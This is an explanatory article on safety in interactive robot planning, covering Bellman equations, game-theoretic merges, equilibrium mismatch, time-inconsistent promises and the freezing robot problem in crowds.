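# Safety of robots that plan among people and other agents

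## What does a robot assume when it treats people as moving obstacles?

Interactive planning is the part of robotics in which machines choose their movements while people, or other machines, choose theirs in the same space. Examples include driverless cars, robot arms that work beside people in factories, and mobile robots that fetch and carry things in a house. The subject draws on control theory, which supplies methods for steering a physical system towards a goal, and on game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on the decisions of others. Its central safety question is what anyone can promise about such a robot when the people around it watch it and adjust their behaviour.

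Suppose a driverless car is in a city lane that ends in a hundred metres, and a person in the next lane is driving roughly level with it at about the same speed. The car has to merge ahead of that driver or behind. If it starts to move over, the driver may brake to let it in or speed up to close the gap, depending partly on how early and how firmly the car moves. The same problem arises in factories, where a worker who sees a robot arm start towards one part may reach for another, and in homes, where the way a robot holds a mug as it hands it over limits how the person can grip it.

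Dragan (2017) argued in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that people are more than moving obstacles, because they react to what the robot does. Many robots still plan as if people did not react. Starting with a robot that is alone makes it easiest to see what this leaves out.

### Planning in an empty world

Optimal control means choosing a sequence of actions that minimises a cost, given a model of how the world responds. The model starts from the state, x. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the smallest set of variables that, together with future actions, determines everything that happens next, regardless of how the robot reached that state. Position, heading and speed may be enough for a car in town, but the tyres and suspension also matter for a racing car. An action, u, is a command such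 as a steering angle or an acceleration. The function f(x,u) gives the next state, and c(x,u) gives the cost of the step, which can include lost time, discomfort or closeness to a collision. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

Write V(x) for the lowest total cost that the robot can achieve from state x onwards. Then V satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(x) = min over u of [c(x,u) + V(f(x,u))]

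The lowest total cost from the current state is the cost of one step plus the lowest total cost from the state that step leads to, using the action that makes this sum smallest.

Here is the merge worked through with invented numbers. The car has two steps. In the first, it either accelerates hard, at a cost of 3, and ends up ahead of the human driver, or brakes, at a cost of 1, and ends up behind. In the second, it changes lane, which costs 1 from ahead, where the road is clear, and 4 from behind, where it has to wait for a gap. The calculation starts with the last step. There are no further costs after the merge, so V(ahead) = 1 and V(behind) = 4. At the start, V = min(3 + 1, 1 + 4) = 4, so the car should accelerate, even though braking has a lower cost in the first step.

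One of those numbers depends on a person. Changing lane from ahead costs 1 only if the human driver does not speed up.

The backward calculation, known as dynamic programming, finds the best move from every point, not only the best route from the start. Gammelli and colleagues work through a map of eight points on which the direct link from one point to the goal costs 8. The calculation finds a detour from that point costing 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, which reduces the cost of the whole trip from 19 to 18. But if the state has n variables and each can take M values, the robot must solve the equation Mⁿ times for every time step. Two cars, each with two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, have eight variables in total. If each variable can take 50 values, there are about 39 trillion states.

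Few robots can do this, so most use receding-horizon planning, also called model predictive control. They plan a short way ahead, carry out the first step, measure the state again and make a new plan. Chemical plants adopted the method in the 1970s, and their processes were slow enough for the computers of the time to keep up. Robots now replan tens or hundreds of times a second. According to Gammelli and colleagues, virtually all optimal control in practice works this way.

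A short planning horizon can leave a car too little room to stop. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If its planner looks only one second ahead, it won't account for a parked lorry until the lorry is 20 metres away, which is too close for the car to stop in time. Designers guard against this by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the car can still stay safe, for instance by stopping. Replanning alone is not enough, because the quality of the feedback also depends on sensing, prediction and computing time (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026).

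Replanning helps a good deal around people, even if the robot's model of them is crude. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 participants solved routing puzzles together with a robot avatar. In one condition, the robot computed the best joint plan at the start and carried out its share whatever the person did. In another, it recomputed the joint plan each time the person reached a target. Teams finished significantly faster with the replanning robot. The robot couldn't injure anyone in an on-screen puzzle, so the result concerns efficiency and not safety.

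### Forecast first, plan second

The most common way to bring people into this scheme is predict-then-plan, in which the robot forecasts where others will go, then plans around the forecast as if it could not change. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues observed that most published approaches fed predicted trajectories to the planner as "unalterable moving obstacles". In *INTERACT* (2026), Distelzweig, Look and colleagues still describe perception, prediction, planning and control, in that order, as the predominant sequence in driving systems built from separate modules.

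The forecasts can be very simple. The benchmark nuPlan tests planners in simulations built from real driving logs. The strongest planners on it that took account of other road users assumed that each would keep its current velocity. Distelzweig and colleagues then outperformed them with a planner that makes a separate forecast for each manoeuvre the car is considering. The gain was largest in the scenes with the most interaction.

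Suppose the car on the city street forecasts that the human driver will keep the same speed and occupy the space it needs to merge. The planner rejects the merge. That forecast may be accurate if the car stays in its lane but wrong if the car moves over. Distelzweig and colleagues stress that better forecasting of the same kind therefore cannot fix the problem. A forecast that ignores the robot's own plan in effect assumes that no one will react to the robot, which usually makes the robot too cautious and can make it freeze. Receding-horizon planning only partly solves this problem. If the driver slows down, the next forecast will include the slowing, but the car would have to start moving over to find out whether the driver would slow, and the planner has already rejected that move.

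### Five assumptions

The Bellman equation and the practice of replanning rest on five assumptions that hold when a robot acts alone. A predict-then-plan robot makes the same assumptions and treats people as part of the dynamics f, like the road surface and the wind. All five assumptions can fail when the people are also making choices.

1. *The world's response law does not depend on the robot's policy.* The next state may depend on the robot's action, but the function f that links them stays the same whichever policy the robot follows. Ice responds to braking. It does not respond to a car's reputation for braking early, as drivers may.

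2. *One objective defines "best", so the optimal value is unique.* For a problem with a finite horizon, or an endless one that discounts later costs, the optimal value is the only solution of the Bellman equations, a standard theorem that *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates. Several policies may tie for best, but they tie at the same total. In the merge, V at the start is 4 and nothing else.

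3. *Re-solving later confirms the plan.* If the best route from Seattle to Los Angeles runs through San Francisco, its last part is also the best route from San Francisco to Los Angeles; the example comes from *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Were there a better last part, the traveller could swap it in and improve the whole trip, which contradicts the claim that the trip was already the best. This is the principle of optimality, and the backward calculation depends on it. With random events in the model, the thing that stays optimal is the policy and not any fixed list of actions.

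4. *More options or information never hurt.* The minimum over a larger set of actions cannot exceed the minimum over a smaller one. Give the merging car the further option of stopping at the kerb for a cost of 6, and V stays at 4. Extra information works in the same way, because a robot that receives it can always follow the policy it would have followed without it. (Computing time is a separate matter.)

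5. *Uncertainty is noise and does not reason about the robot.* The standard treatment adds a random disturbance to f and minimises the expected cost. The disturbance comes from a known distribution that depends only on the current state and action. One of the exercises set by Gammelli and colleagues has a drone crossing a storm on a grid. Ten cells from the storm's eye, the wind takes over the drone's move with a probability of about 61%; at twenty cells the figure is about 14%. However bad the weather, the wind never works out where the drone is heading in order to get there first.

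### The language of games

If we treat the human driver as someone who makes choices, the merge becomes a dynamic game. This is a control problem where several agents with their own objectives act on a shared state over time. The next state is now f(x, u_R, u_H), where x is the current state, u_R is the robot's action and u_H is the human's. Each agent's costs depend on both actions. In Dragan's formulation, neither agent necessarily knows what the other wants.

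A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its plan alone. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) gives a small merging example in which vehicle A yields or accelerates while vehicle B merges early or late. If A yields, it scores 2 when B merges early and 5 when B merges late; if A accelerates, it scores 1 and 3. A therefore does better to yield, whatever B does. If B, when A yields, would score 3 for merging early and 1 for merging late, the equilibrium is for A to yield and B to merge early. A then scores 2. It would score 5 if B merged late, but it cannot get that score by changing only its own plan.

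In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower chooses its best response. Predict-then-plan has this structure with the human as leader, because the robot treats the human's path as fixed and plans its own around it. A robot can also plan as the leader, assuming the human will adapt to it. This still expects only one side to adapt, and Fisac and colleagues warn that planning this way can make a car undesirably aggressive.

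In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Car racing is close to zero-sum. Safety engineers use zero-sum games to model a worst-case human, because a robot that can keep clear of an opponent who is trying to hit it can also keep clear of any real person with the same speed and reach.

The last distinction is between open-loop and feedback plans. An open-loop plan fixes all actions in advance, such as "accelerate for two seconds, then move over". A feedback plan lets each action depend on the current state, such as "move over if the gap exceeds ten metres, otherwise drop back". *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) describes the difference by what agents observe, which is only the starting state under open-loop play and the current state at every step under feedback play. For a robot alone in a fully predictable world, the best open-loop plan does as well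 as the best feedback plan. Feedback plans suit interaction better but take more computing, according to *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026). Receding-horizon planning is a compromise in which the robot makes an open-loop plan and replaces it before carrying out most of it.

### Four kinds of safety claim

Developers who call a robot safe around people may be making any of four different claims, and each needs different evidence.

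The strongest safety claim is that the robot avoids harm whatever the people do. Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, consider a human driver who approaches a crossing and may either brake or drive on. With two choices at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible futures. A robust planner has to keep a safe distance in all of them, including those that no reasonable driver would cause. It doesn't need to estimate what the driver is likely to do, but it is more cautious as a result. The designers still have to list what the driver could do, and the safety claim covers only the behaviour on that list.

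A weaker safety claim assumes that others behave reasonably. For example, a car might be guaranteed never to run into the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle does not brake harder than a stated limit. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye, offers this type of guarantee. If the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the limit, the guarantee no longer applies, though the car may still avoid a crash.

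The third claim limits the probability of a collision. In Börve and colleagues' version, the chance of any collision within the planning horizon must not exceed a threshold ε. The meaning of such a limit depends on what it is counted over. A limit of one in ten thousand for each encounter permits, on average, one collision in ten thousand encounters, and a fleet of cars may have ten thousand encounters in a day. The planner must also learn from data how often drivers brake or drive on, and its estimate will be off. Börve and colleagues therefore plan for the worst distribution within a certain distance of the estimate. In their worked example, that distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data. With little data, their planner behaves much like the robust one, and with plenty, it approaches a planner that knows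 the true probabilities.

Judging a robot's safety by its track record requires no model of people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports these figures alongside a decision by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The ban is consistent with the crash figures, because a low average crash rate over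 many miles does not rule out a fault in one kind of situation. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles.

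## What changes in the mathematics when other agents choose too?

In the merge example, changing lane from ahead cost the car 1 if the human driver did not speed up. Suppose it costs 6 if the driver does speed up. Accelerating first then costs 3 + 6 = 9, against 1 + 4 = 5 for braking, so the car should brake. The car's best first move now depends on what the driver will do next, and a driver watching the car will decide that partly by what they expect the car to do.

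### One equation for each agent

Write π_R for the robot's policy and π_H for the human's. Each agent has its own costs and its own value function, so two equations replace the single Bellman equation:

V_R(x) = min over u_R of [c_R(x, u_R, π_H(x)) + V_R(f(x, u_R, π_H(x)))]

V_H(x) = min over u_H of [c_H(x, π_R(x), u_H) + V_H(f(x, π_R(x), u_H))]

π_R(x) is the action that achieves the first minimum, and π_H(x) the second. Each equation contains the other agent's policy, so the two must be solved together. A pair of policies that solves both at every state is a Nash equilibrium in feedback plans. *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Starr and Ho, 1968) gives the continuous-time version, a set of coupled differential equations with one per player.

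The first of the five assumptions was that the world's response law does not depend on the robot's policy. This fails when a human chooses too, because the law the robot faces is now f(x, u_R, π_H(x)), and the human chooses π_H in response to π_R. For example, a driver will speed up if they have learned that the car always drops back when challenged, but brake if they have learned that it holds its course. The positions, the speeds and the car's action at that moment may be identical in both cases.

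The backward calculation keeps the same outline, but each step becomes harder. A robot alone picks the smallest number from a finite list, and there always is one. With two agents, the planner has to find an equilibrium of a small game. Each entry in the game is the cost of the step plus the cost of continuing from the state it leads to. The game can have several equilibria or, if the agents aren't allowed to randomise, none. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, ran a calculation of this kind for two cars on a grid of nine cells. They had to assume that it would converge and that every state would have an equilibrium, because no general theorem ensures either.

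### Three answers to one merge

The problem is clearest when we treat the merge as a single choice that both cars make at the same moment. Each car either goes or yields. In the payoffs below, the robot's is listed first, and higher is better.

| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | −100, −100 | 2, 0 |
| **Robot yields** | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

The robot does better to go if the driver yields (2 against −1) and to yield if the driver goes (0 against −100). The same holds for the driver, so there are two equilibria without randomness: the robot goes and the driver yields, or the driver goes and the robot yields.

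In a third equilibrium, both cars choose at random. Let p be the probability that the other car goes. Going is worth −100p + 2(1 − p) on average, and yielding is worth −(1 − p). A car has no reason to randomise unless these are equal, which requires p = 3/103, or about 2.9%. About 94% of encounters then end in a standoff, where both cars yield and neither takes the gap. One car merges ahead of the other in only about 6% of encounters, and they crash in about 1 in 1,179. The average payoff to each car is −0.97, which is worse than the 0 it would get by always yielding to a car that is certain to go. Changing the crash payoff from −100 to −1,000 reduces crashes to about 1 in 112,000 encounters but raises standoffs to more than 99%.

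The random equilibrium matters because it is the only one in which both cars follow the same rule. If two cars run identical software and nothing in the situation distinguishes their roles, they cannot reach either of the other two equilibria.

So the second assumption, that the optimal value is unique, fails as well. Here the merge is worth 2, 0 or −0.97 to the robot, depending on the equilibrium, and knowing every payoff exactly is not enough to determine which equilibrium applies. If each car plays its part in the equilibrium that favours it, both go and they collide, even though neither has miscalculated.

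### When the plans do not match

Encounters with more people have more equilibria. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, simulated a robot and several people crossing an open space, each trying to reach a goal with little effort and no collisions. With two players they found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of crossing, and the player who crossed first did slightly better. With three players they found eight kinds. In two, everyone circles the middle at nearly constant speed, either clockwise or anticlockwise. The other six correspond to the possible orders of crossing.

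Their robot tries to infer which equilibrium the others are following. It starts from 50 randomly chosen sets of strategies and solves the game from each to get a collection of equilibria. At every time step it solves again, compares each equilibrium's prediction with how people moved, and gives more weight to those that predicted well. It then plays its own part in the most likely one. Over 100 simulated crossings with three players, this lowered all three players' costs compared with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. With five players, the robot itself gained even more. However, the "people" were simulated players who had already agreed to follow an equilibrium from the same solver, so the experiment measures how much inference helps when the robot's model of people is right.

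Two robots can collide even if both keep replanning as they see that the other is not doing what they expected. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated driving and racing. Its planner searches for equilibria, which are joint trajectories from which no robot could gain by deviating alone, and picks the one that scores best on a chosen overall objective. At a four-way crossing, shifting the weight in that objective from one robot to the other changes which of them crosses first. If all the robots use the same objective, they should settle on the same equilibrium. When the researchers gave robots trajectories from different equilibria and did not let them replan, most cases ended in a collision. When each robot instead replanned at every step for the equilibrium that was best for itself, almost all scenarios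 still ended in a collision. The exceptions had simple geometry, such as two cars starting far apart on a track.

This was a harsh test, because every robot insisted on its own favourite equilibrium and moved in one-second steps, while some planners revise their plans tens of times a second. It still shows that replanning alone does not bring robots to the same equilibrium. If both cars respond to a near miss by recomputing the plan in which the other gives way, they get the same answer as before. Engle and colleagues suggest that mismatches of this kind may also contribute to some crashes between human drivers. They cite a 2013 report in which a driver's failure to judge another's path or speed contributed to at least 13% of accidents in the United States. That category must also include simple misjudgements of distance, so it is weak evidence for their idea.

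Qi and colleagues took a different approach, in which the robot does not choose an equilibrium in advance. Two cars meet in a corridor too narrow for both, and one must pull into a side space while the other drives through. Each car keeps a number z, which the researchers call its opinion. A positive z means one role and a negative z the other. In the version for opposite roles, the first car's opinion changes at the rate

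dz₁/dt = −d·z₁ + ρ·tanh(κ(z₁ − z₂))

and the second car's follows the same equation with the labels swapped. The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero. The second pushes it away from the other car's opinion, and the tanh function caps the push. If ρ is greater than d/2κ, the push is stronger than the pull near zero. Any small difference between the two opinions then grows until the cars have opposite roles. The cars do not communicate, and each estimates the other's opinion from the way it moves. Two opinions that start exactly equal would, in theory, settle at zero and stay there, but real measurements are never exactly equal.

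The researchers simulated each pairing of strategies 100 times. Two cars always succeeded when committed to the same equilibrium and always failed when committed to different ones. A rule that gave priority to the car nearer the narrow stretch succeeded in 76% of runs when both cars used it. It failed when the cars were almost equally near, because noise and delay could give them different results for which was nearer. Against a car committed to one equilibrium, the same rule succeeded in only 48% to 65% of runs. The opinion-guided car succeeded in every run against every type of opponent. In a second simulation, two robot arms moved cubes across a shared table. They finished in all 20 trials with the opinion method, but in only 11 of 20 when one arm always had priority, partly because the arm without priority kept waiting when the other was delayed.

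The method works for two agents choosing between two options, and the researchers say that extending it to more agents or more options is not straightforward. It also assumes that the other agent is willing to play its part in at least one of the acceptable outcomes. The method is reliable because the car adapts to any committed opponent, but the car therefore gives way to every driver who commits first, a drawback that the success rates do not show.

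### Promises that a replanning robot cannot keep

The third assumption, that re-solving a problem later confirms the original plan, fails in a second example. A robot car wants to turn into a narrow side street, but a driver waiting to leave the street is in the way. The robot gains 3 if the driver pulls out early, ahead of it. The driver then needs the robot to slow down, which lowers the robot's payoff by 1. The driver gets 1 if they pull out and the robot slows, −5 if they pull out and it does not, and 0 if they stay put.

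Before the driver moves, the robot's best plan is to promise to slow. If the driver believes the promise and pulls in, the robot gets 3 − 1 = 2, whereas it gets 0 if the driver stays out. Once the driver has pulled in, the robot already has the 3, and slowing would only reduce its payoff by 1. A robot that replans at this point will therefore not slow down. A driver who understands this stays out, and both get 0, while a driver who trusts the promise gets −5.

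Game theorists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is optimal when the agent makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out. This happens even though nobody has learned anything new and the robot's objective hasn't changed. The robot made the promise to change the driver's decision, so once the driver has decided, the promise is of no further use to the robot. This cannot happen when a robot plans alone, because no part of its plan exists to influence someone who is anticipating it.

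The classic source for this result is *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* (Simaan and Cruz, 1973), which uses a simple two-stage game to illustrate how leaders' strategies behave. *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games* (Cruz, 1975) explains that as long as the leader keeps to its announced strategy, the follower faces an ordinary control problem, and the principle of optimality holds for the follower. In general it does not hold for the leader. Cruz added that if the leader may recompute at fixed intervals, it may carry out only the first part of each plan before replacing it, as a receding-horizon planner does, so that its strategy fluctuates.

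One remedy is to restrict the leader to plans that will still be its best choice later. Cruz describes a Stackelberg strategy that has this property and is calculated backwards from the end. With this strategy, the robot announces only what it will actually do, but it still cannot credibly promise to slow. In the example, it would announce that it will not slow, the driver would stay out, and both would get 0.

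To get the payoff of 2, the robot has to commit itself to slowing. Its designers could program it to slow whenever it has signalled that it will, or add a penalty of more than 1 for breaking that promise. The driver has to know about the commitment, and pulling in is worth the risk only if the driver is more than five-sixths sure that the robot will slow. For a fleet of cars, a reputation could have the same effect, since breaking a promise gains 1 now but may lose 2 in each later encounter. But a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead does not count later encounters, so the designers would have to include the value of the reputation in its objective.

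In some games, the leader has nothing to gain by announcing one thing and doing another. *Perfect Uncontrollable Differential Games* (Cellini, Lambertini and Leitmann, 2004) describes a class in which the follower's best action at each moment does not depend on the leader's action. *On Time Consistency in Stackelberg Differential Games* (Mino, 2001) identifies a class in which the leader's fixed plan coincides with the feedback solution. The side-street example belongs to neither class, because the driver's decision depends entirely on what the robot will do.

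Even without a leader, agents that re-optimise at every step can miss a better outcome. Starr and Ho give an example in which two players play the same small game twice. In equilibrium, each loses 4 per round, or 8 in total. If they instead took turns, with one losing 0 and the other 5 in the first round and the roles reversed in the second, each would lose only 5 in total. But the player due to lose 5 in the second round can lose only 4 by switching actions, so the arrangement depends on trusting that player not to optimise. Drivers who take turns where two lanes merge have this kind of arrangement.

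### More options and more information can hurt

The fourth assumption, that extra options and extra information never make a robot worse off, fails when other agents choose too. If the robot in the merge example is a heavy lorry and the driver can see that it cannot brake in time, the driver's only sensible choice is to yield, and the robot gets 2. With better brakes, the robot could yield instead, so the two other equilibria, in which it gets 0 or −0.97, also become possible. Because the driver knows about the brakes, they can leave the robot worse off even if it never uses them. Similarly, the robot in the side-street example would get 2 instead of 0 if it were unable to break its promise.

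Information can hurt in the same way. Suppose the robot gets a sensor that shows it the driver's move before it has to choose, and the driver knows this. The driver goes, the robot sees it and yields, and the robot gets 0. Without the sensor, it had a chance of reaching the equilibrium where it gets 2. The sensor still improves safety, because the robot never drives into a car it has seen going, and crashes and standoffs both disappear.

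Information does not always help the group either. Starr and Ho describe a two-stage game in which each player wants to keep its own cost low. If both players must fix their two moves at the start (open-loop plans), they reach an equilibrium with costs of 3 and 2. If both can see the state of the game before their second move (feedback plans), the equilibrium costs are 4 and 4. Each player now expects the other to do whatever is best from the new state, which rules out sequences of moves that would have left both better off. Because the two kinds of plan can lead to different outcomes in a game, engineers who compute an open-loop equilibrium because it is easier may be solving a different problem from the one the robot faces.

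### What each side believes about the other

The fifth assumption treated uncertainty as noise that does not reason about the robot. In the merge, the robot should go only if it estimates a probability below 3/103, or about 2.9%, that the driver will go. A driver who knows this can make the robot yield with a small lurch forward that raises its estimate to 5%, even if the driver never intended to go. Designers who foresee this could make the robot give less weight to small lurches, but a driver who does mean to go would then have to lurch harder to make the robot yield.

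Each of these steps adds a layer of belief. The robot's estimate of the probability that the driver will go is a single number between 0 and 1. The driver does not know that number, so the driver's belief about it is a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot's belief about the driver's belief is a distribution over such distributions, and the layers can continue without end. Krusniak, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* that the space of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of layers. Planning in games where players see only part of the state is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows.

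Krusniak and colleagues avoid the layers with a shortcut. Each player keeps one joint probability distribution over where everyone is and what everyone has observed so far. Because this distribution largely ignores what the player itself has actually seen, all the players can in principle compute the same one, and nobody has to guess what the others believe. In a simulated game of tag between two drones with limited fields of view, a pursuer that planned for what it might learn later had an average cost of 9.97, against 12.58 for one that did not. (The cost measures distance from an evader that did not plan for information either.)

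The shortcut still relies on both drones finding the same equilibrium. In one run, the pursuer's solution had the evader turning right at the boundary, while the evader's solution had it turning left, so the pursuer went the wrong way. Solving for several equilibria at once improved performance for both players, but it takes more computing, and the method is already too slow for real time. Each plan took 100 rounds of calculation, at about 0.085 seconds per player per round.

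### The cost of adding agents

Games take much more computation to solve as agents are added, even when every agent can see everything. A third car would multiply the 39 trillion states of the two-car example by about six million. If each car chooses among five manoeuvres, there are 25 combinations for two cars, 125 for three and 3,125 for five, and the planner has to check whether any car would gain by changing only its own manoeuvre.

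Engle and colleagues timed their planner on a laptop with different numbers of robots. For one goal distance on a two-lane road, it took 0.034 seconds with two robots and 10.7 seconds with three. On a map without obstacles, it took 3.3 seconds with two and 396 seconds with three. At a simple crossroads, where each robot had few choices, adding robots made little difference. These times exclude preparing the maps of possible movements, which took several hours for an overtaking scenario.

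Faster methods look for a weaker kind of solution. The solver that Peters and colleagues used in 2020 approximates local equilibria, in which no player gains by a small change of plan. A local equilibrium may not be a true equilibrium, because a player who would not gain by edging sideways might still gain by overtaking. The solver took about 50 milliseconds to find a local equilibrium from scratch with three players and 285 milliseconds with five. Starting from the previous solution cut this to about 2 milliseconds with three players, fast enough to track dozens of possible equilibria in real time, but only to 131 milliseconds with five. With five players, a full planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, during which a car at 20 metres a second travels 64 metres.

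Dragan adds that even a robot with unlimited computing power would face the problem of many equilibria, and that people do not make everyday decisions by solving games. If so, even an exact solution would rest on a poor model of the person.

### Where planning alone is still good enough

A robot does not need to solve a game when the other agents do not respond to its policy. If π_H is fixed, the robot's equation becomes an ordinary Bellman equation with f(x, u_R, π_H(x)) as the response law. This covers a train, a driver who is looking at a phone, and an agent that reacts by a fixed rule, such as a factory gate that closes whenever anything comes within two metres. The gate responds to the robot's position, but its rule stays the same whatever policy the robot adopts, so a robot that knows the rule can treat it as part of the physics.

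A second exception is weak coupling. Suppose other people's reactions can change the cost of any of the robot's plans by at most ε. A robot that forecasts their movements but ignores their reactions might overestimate the cost of the best plan by up to ε and underestimate the cost of another by up to ε. The plan it picks therefore costs at most 2ε more than the best one. For two cars a hundred metres apart in separate lanes, ε is tiny. In the merge it can be more than 100, because one reaction determines whether the road is clear or the cars crash. Two cars can go from the first situation to the second in seconds, so a robot that ignores reactions by default needs a reliable way to notice when it should start accounting for them. If the coupling disappears entirely, so do the problems with promises. Cellini and colleagues show that when each player's calculation splits into separate parts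 for its own and its rival's variables, fixed plans remain optimal from any later state, both for leaders and for players who move simultaneously.

Starr and Ho point out that the difficulties they describe do not arise in two-player zero-sum games, where the players' interests are purely opposed. The principle of optimality applies to these games because it is reasonable to assume that the opponent will keep choosing whatever is worst for the other player.

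At the other extreme, the robot and the person may want exactly the same thing. Dragan shows that the game then becomes an ordinary planning problem, in which the robot treats the person's movements as extra joints of its own. The robot in the online routing puzzles planned this way and replanned as the person moved.

Some games in which agents have different objectives also reduce to a single objective, including the merge. That objective can be a score of 3 for each outcome in which exactly one car goes, 0 for the standoff and −97 for the crash. When one car alone changes its choice, its payoff and the score change by the same amount. If the driver yields, for example, the robot raises its payoff from −1 to 2 by going, and the score rises from 0 to 3. Game theorists call a game with such a score a potential game, and any outcome with the highest score is an equilibrium. A single planner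 in charge of both cars could therefore solve the merge as an ordinary optimal control problem. However, two outcomes tie for the highest score. A robot alone can break a tie between its best plans any way it likes, but two cars that break the tie separately may both go. They need something both can see and interpret in the same way, such as one car being clearly ahead or a rule about who has priority.

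## Why do cautious robots freeze, and when is stopping itself unsafe?

A robot that yields whenever it is unsure what people will do can freeze in a crowd, where it is unsure almost all the time. A designer who cannot predict people might still choose this rule because when two cars both yield at a merge, they lose time but nobody gets hurt. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. A usable path typically exists, and the people around the robot are often walking along one like it.

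### How a planner runs out of paths

A predict-then-plan robot forecasts each person's path separately, from that person's own past movements. A common forecast assumes that people keep their current velocity, apart from small random changes. The forecast grows more uncertain the further ahead it extends, because no new measurements correct it. Suppose the robot's estimate of a pedestrian's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres a second. The standard deviation of the pedestrian's sideways position is then 0.3 metres one second ahead and 1.2 metres four seconds ahead. At four seconds, a region with a 95% chance of containing the pedestrian is about 4.7 metres wide, and a few such regions cover a whole pavement.

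The planner then checks each possible path against a risk limit, such as a probability of at least 0.95 that the path will be clear. Suppose ten pedestrians are nearby, and each is forecast to leave a path clear with a probability of 0.8. If the forecasts are independent, the probability that all ten leave it clear is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the path fails. For it to pass, each pedestrian would have to leave it clear with a probability of about 0.995, or about 0.9975 if there were twenty pedestrians. If every path fails, the robot can only stop or head for where pedestrians are least likely to be, which is often along a wall.

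### Why better forecasts are not enough

More precise forecasts help prevent freezing in sparse crowds. Some researchers built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others stopped the uncertainty from growing, reasoning that the robot would soon replan with new measurements anyway. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that neither approach can work in general, because a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will go. With perfect forecasts, the planner looks for the robot path f_R that minimizes c(f_R, z₁, …, zₙ), where zᵢ is the known path of person i and c combines the length of f_R with penalties for collisions. The floor area is fixed and each extra person takes up more of it, so the lowest achievable value of c rises as the crowd grows, until there is no free path. Uncertainty makes this worse, because each person then takes up more of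 the floor.

A few people are enough to make a robot freeze. If four people walk shoulder to shoulder down a corridor towards the robot, a precise forecast shows them filling the corridor from wall to wall. People would usually make a gap for someone coming the other way, but this forecast, like the one that ruled out the merge, leaves out their reaction to the robot.

The path past the ten pedestrians becomes acceptable once the planner allows for that reaction. The 0.8 was the probability that a person would happen to leave the path clear. If each person who sees the robot coming makes way with a probability of 0.995, the probability that the whole path is clear rises to 0.951, even though nobody's starting position has changed.

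### Forecasting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman's method, interacting Gaussian processes, builds this expectation into the forecast. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, which here are walking paths. Each person has one, based on their observed positions, and so does the robot, based on its goal. The method multiplies them together with an extra term, ψ, that makes near-collisions unlikely:

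p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f₁ | z₁) ⋯ p(fₙ | zₙ)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the people's possible paths, z stands for the observations, and Z scales the total probability to 1. ψ includes the factor 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²) for every pair of agents at every moment. In this factor, d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the agents overlap, 0.40 when they are h apart and 0.99 when they are 3h apart.

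In the corridor, each person's most likely path is straight ahead, but if everyone goes straight ahead, someone collides with the robot, so ψ makes that set of paths very unlikely. A set in which two people drift apart and the robot passes between them is more probable, because it requires only small departures from what each would have done alone. The robot finds the most probable set of paths, takes the next step of its own path, and recalculates about ten times a second. It does not have to search for an equilibrium, because the model assigns people probable paths rather than objectives.

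### The cafeteria experiment

Trautman tested the method in a student dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during lunch. A wheeled robot had to cross six metres at no more than 0.3 metres a second while three overhead stereo cameras tracked the diners. Signs warned the diners that a robot would be there, but they received no other instructions. The study included 488 runs over about three months, in crowds of up to about one person per square metre, which is close to shoulder to shoulder.

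Trautman followed the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. These runs counted as unsafe. Trautman made these judgements himself and had also designed the cooperative planners. He acknowledged that having someone so close to the robot probably influenced the crowd.

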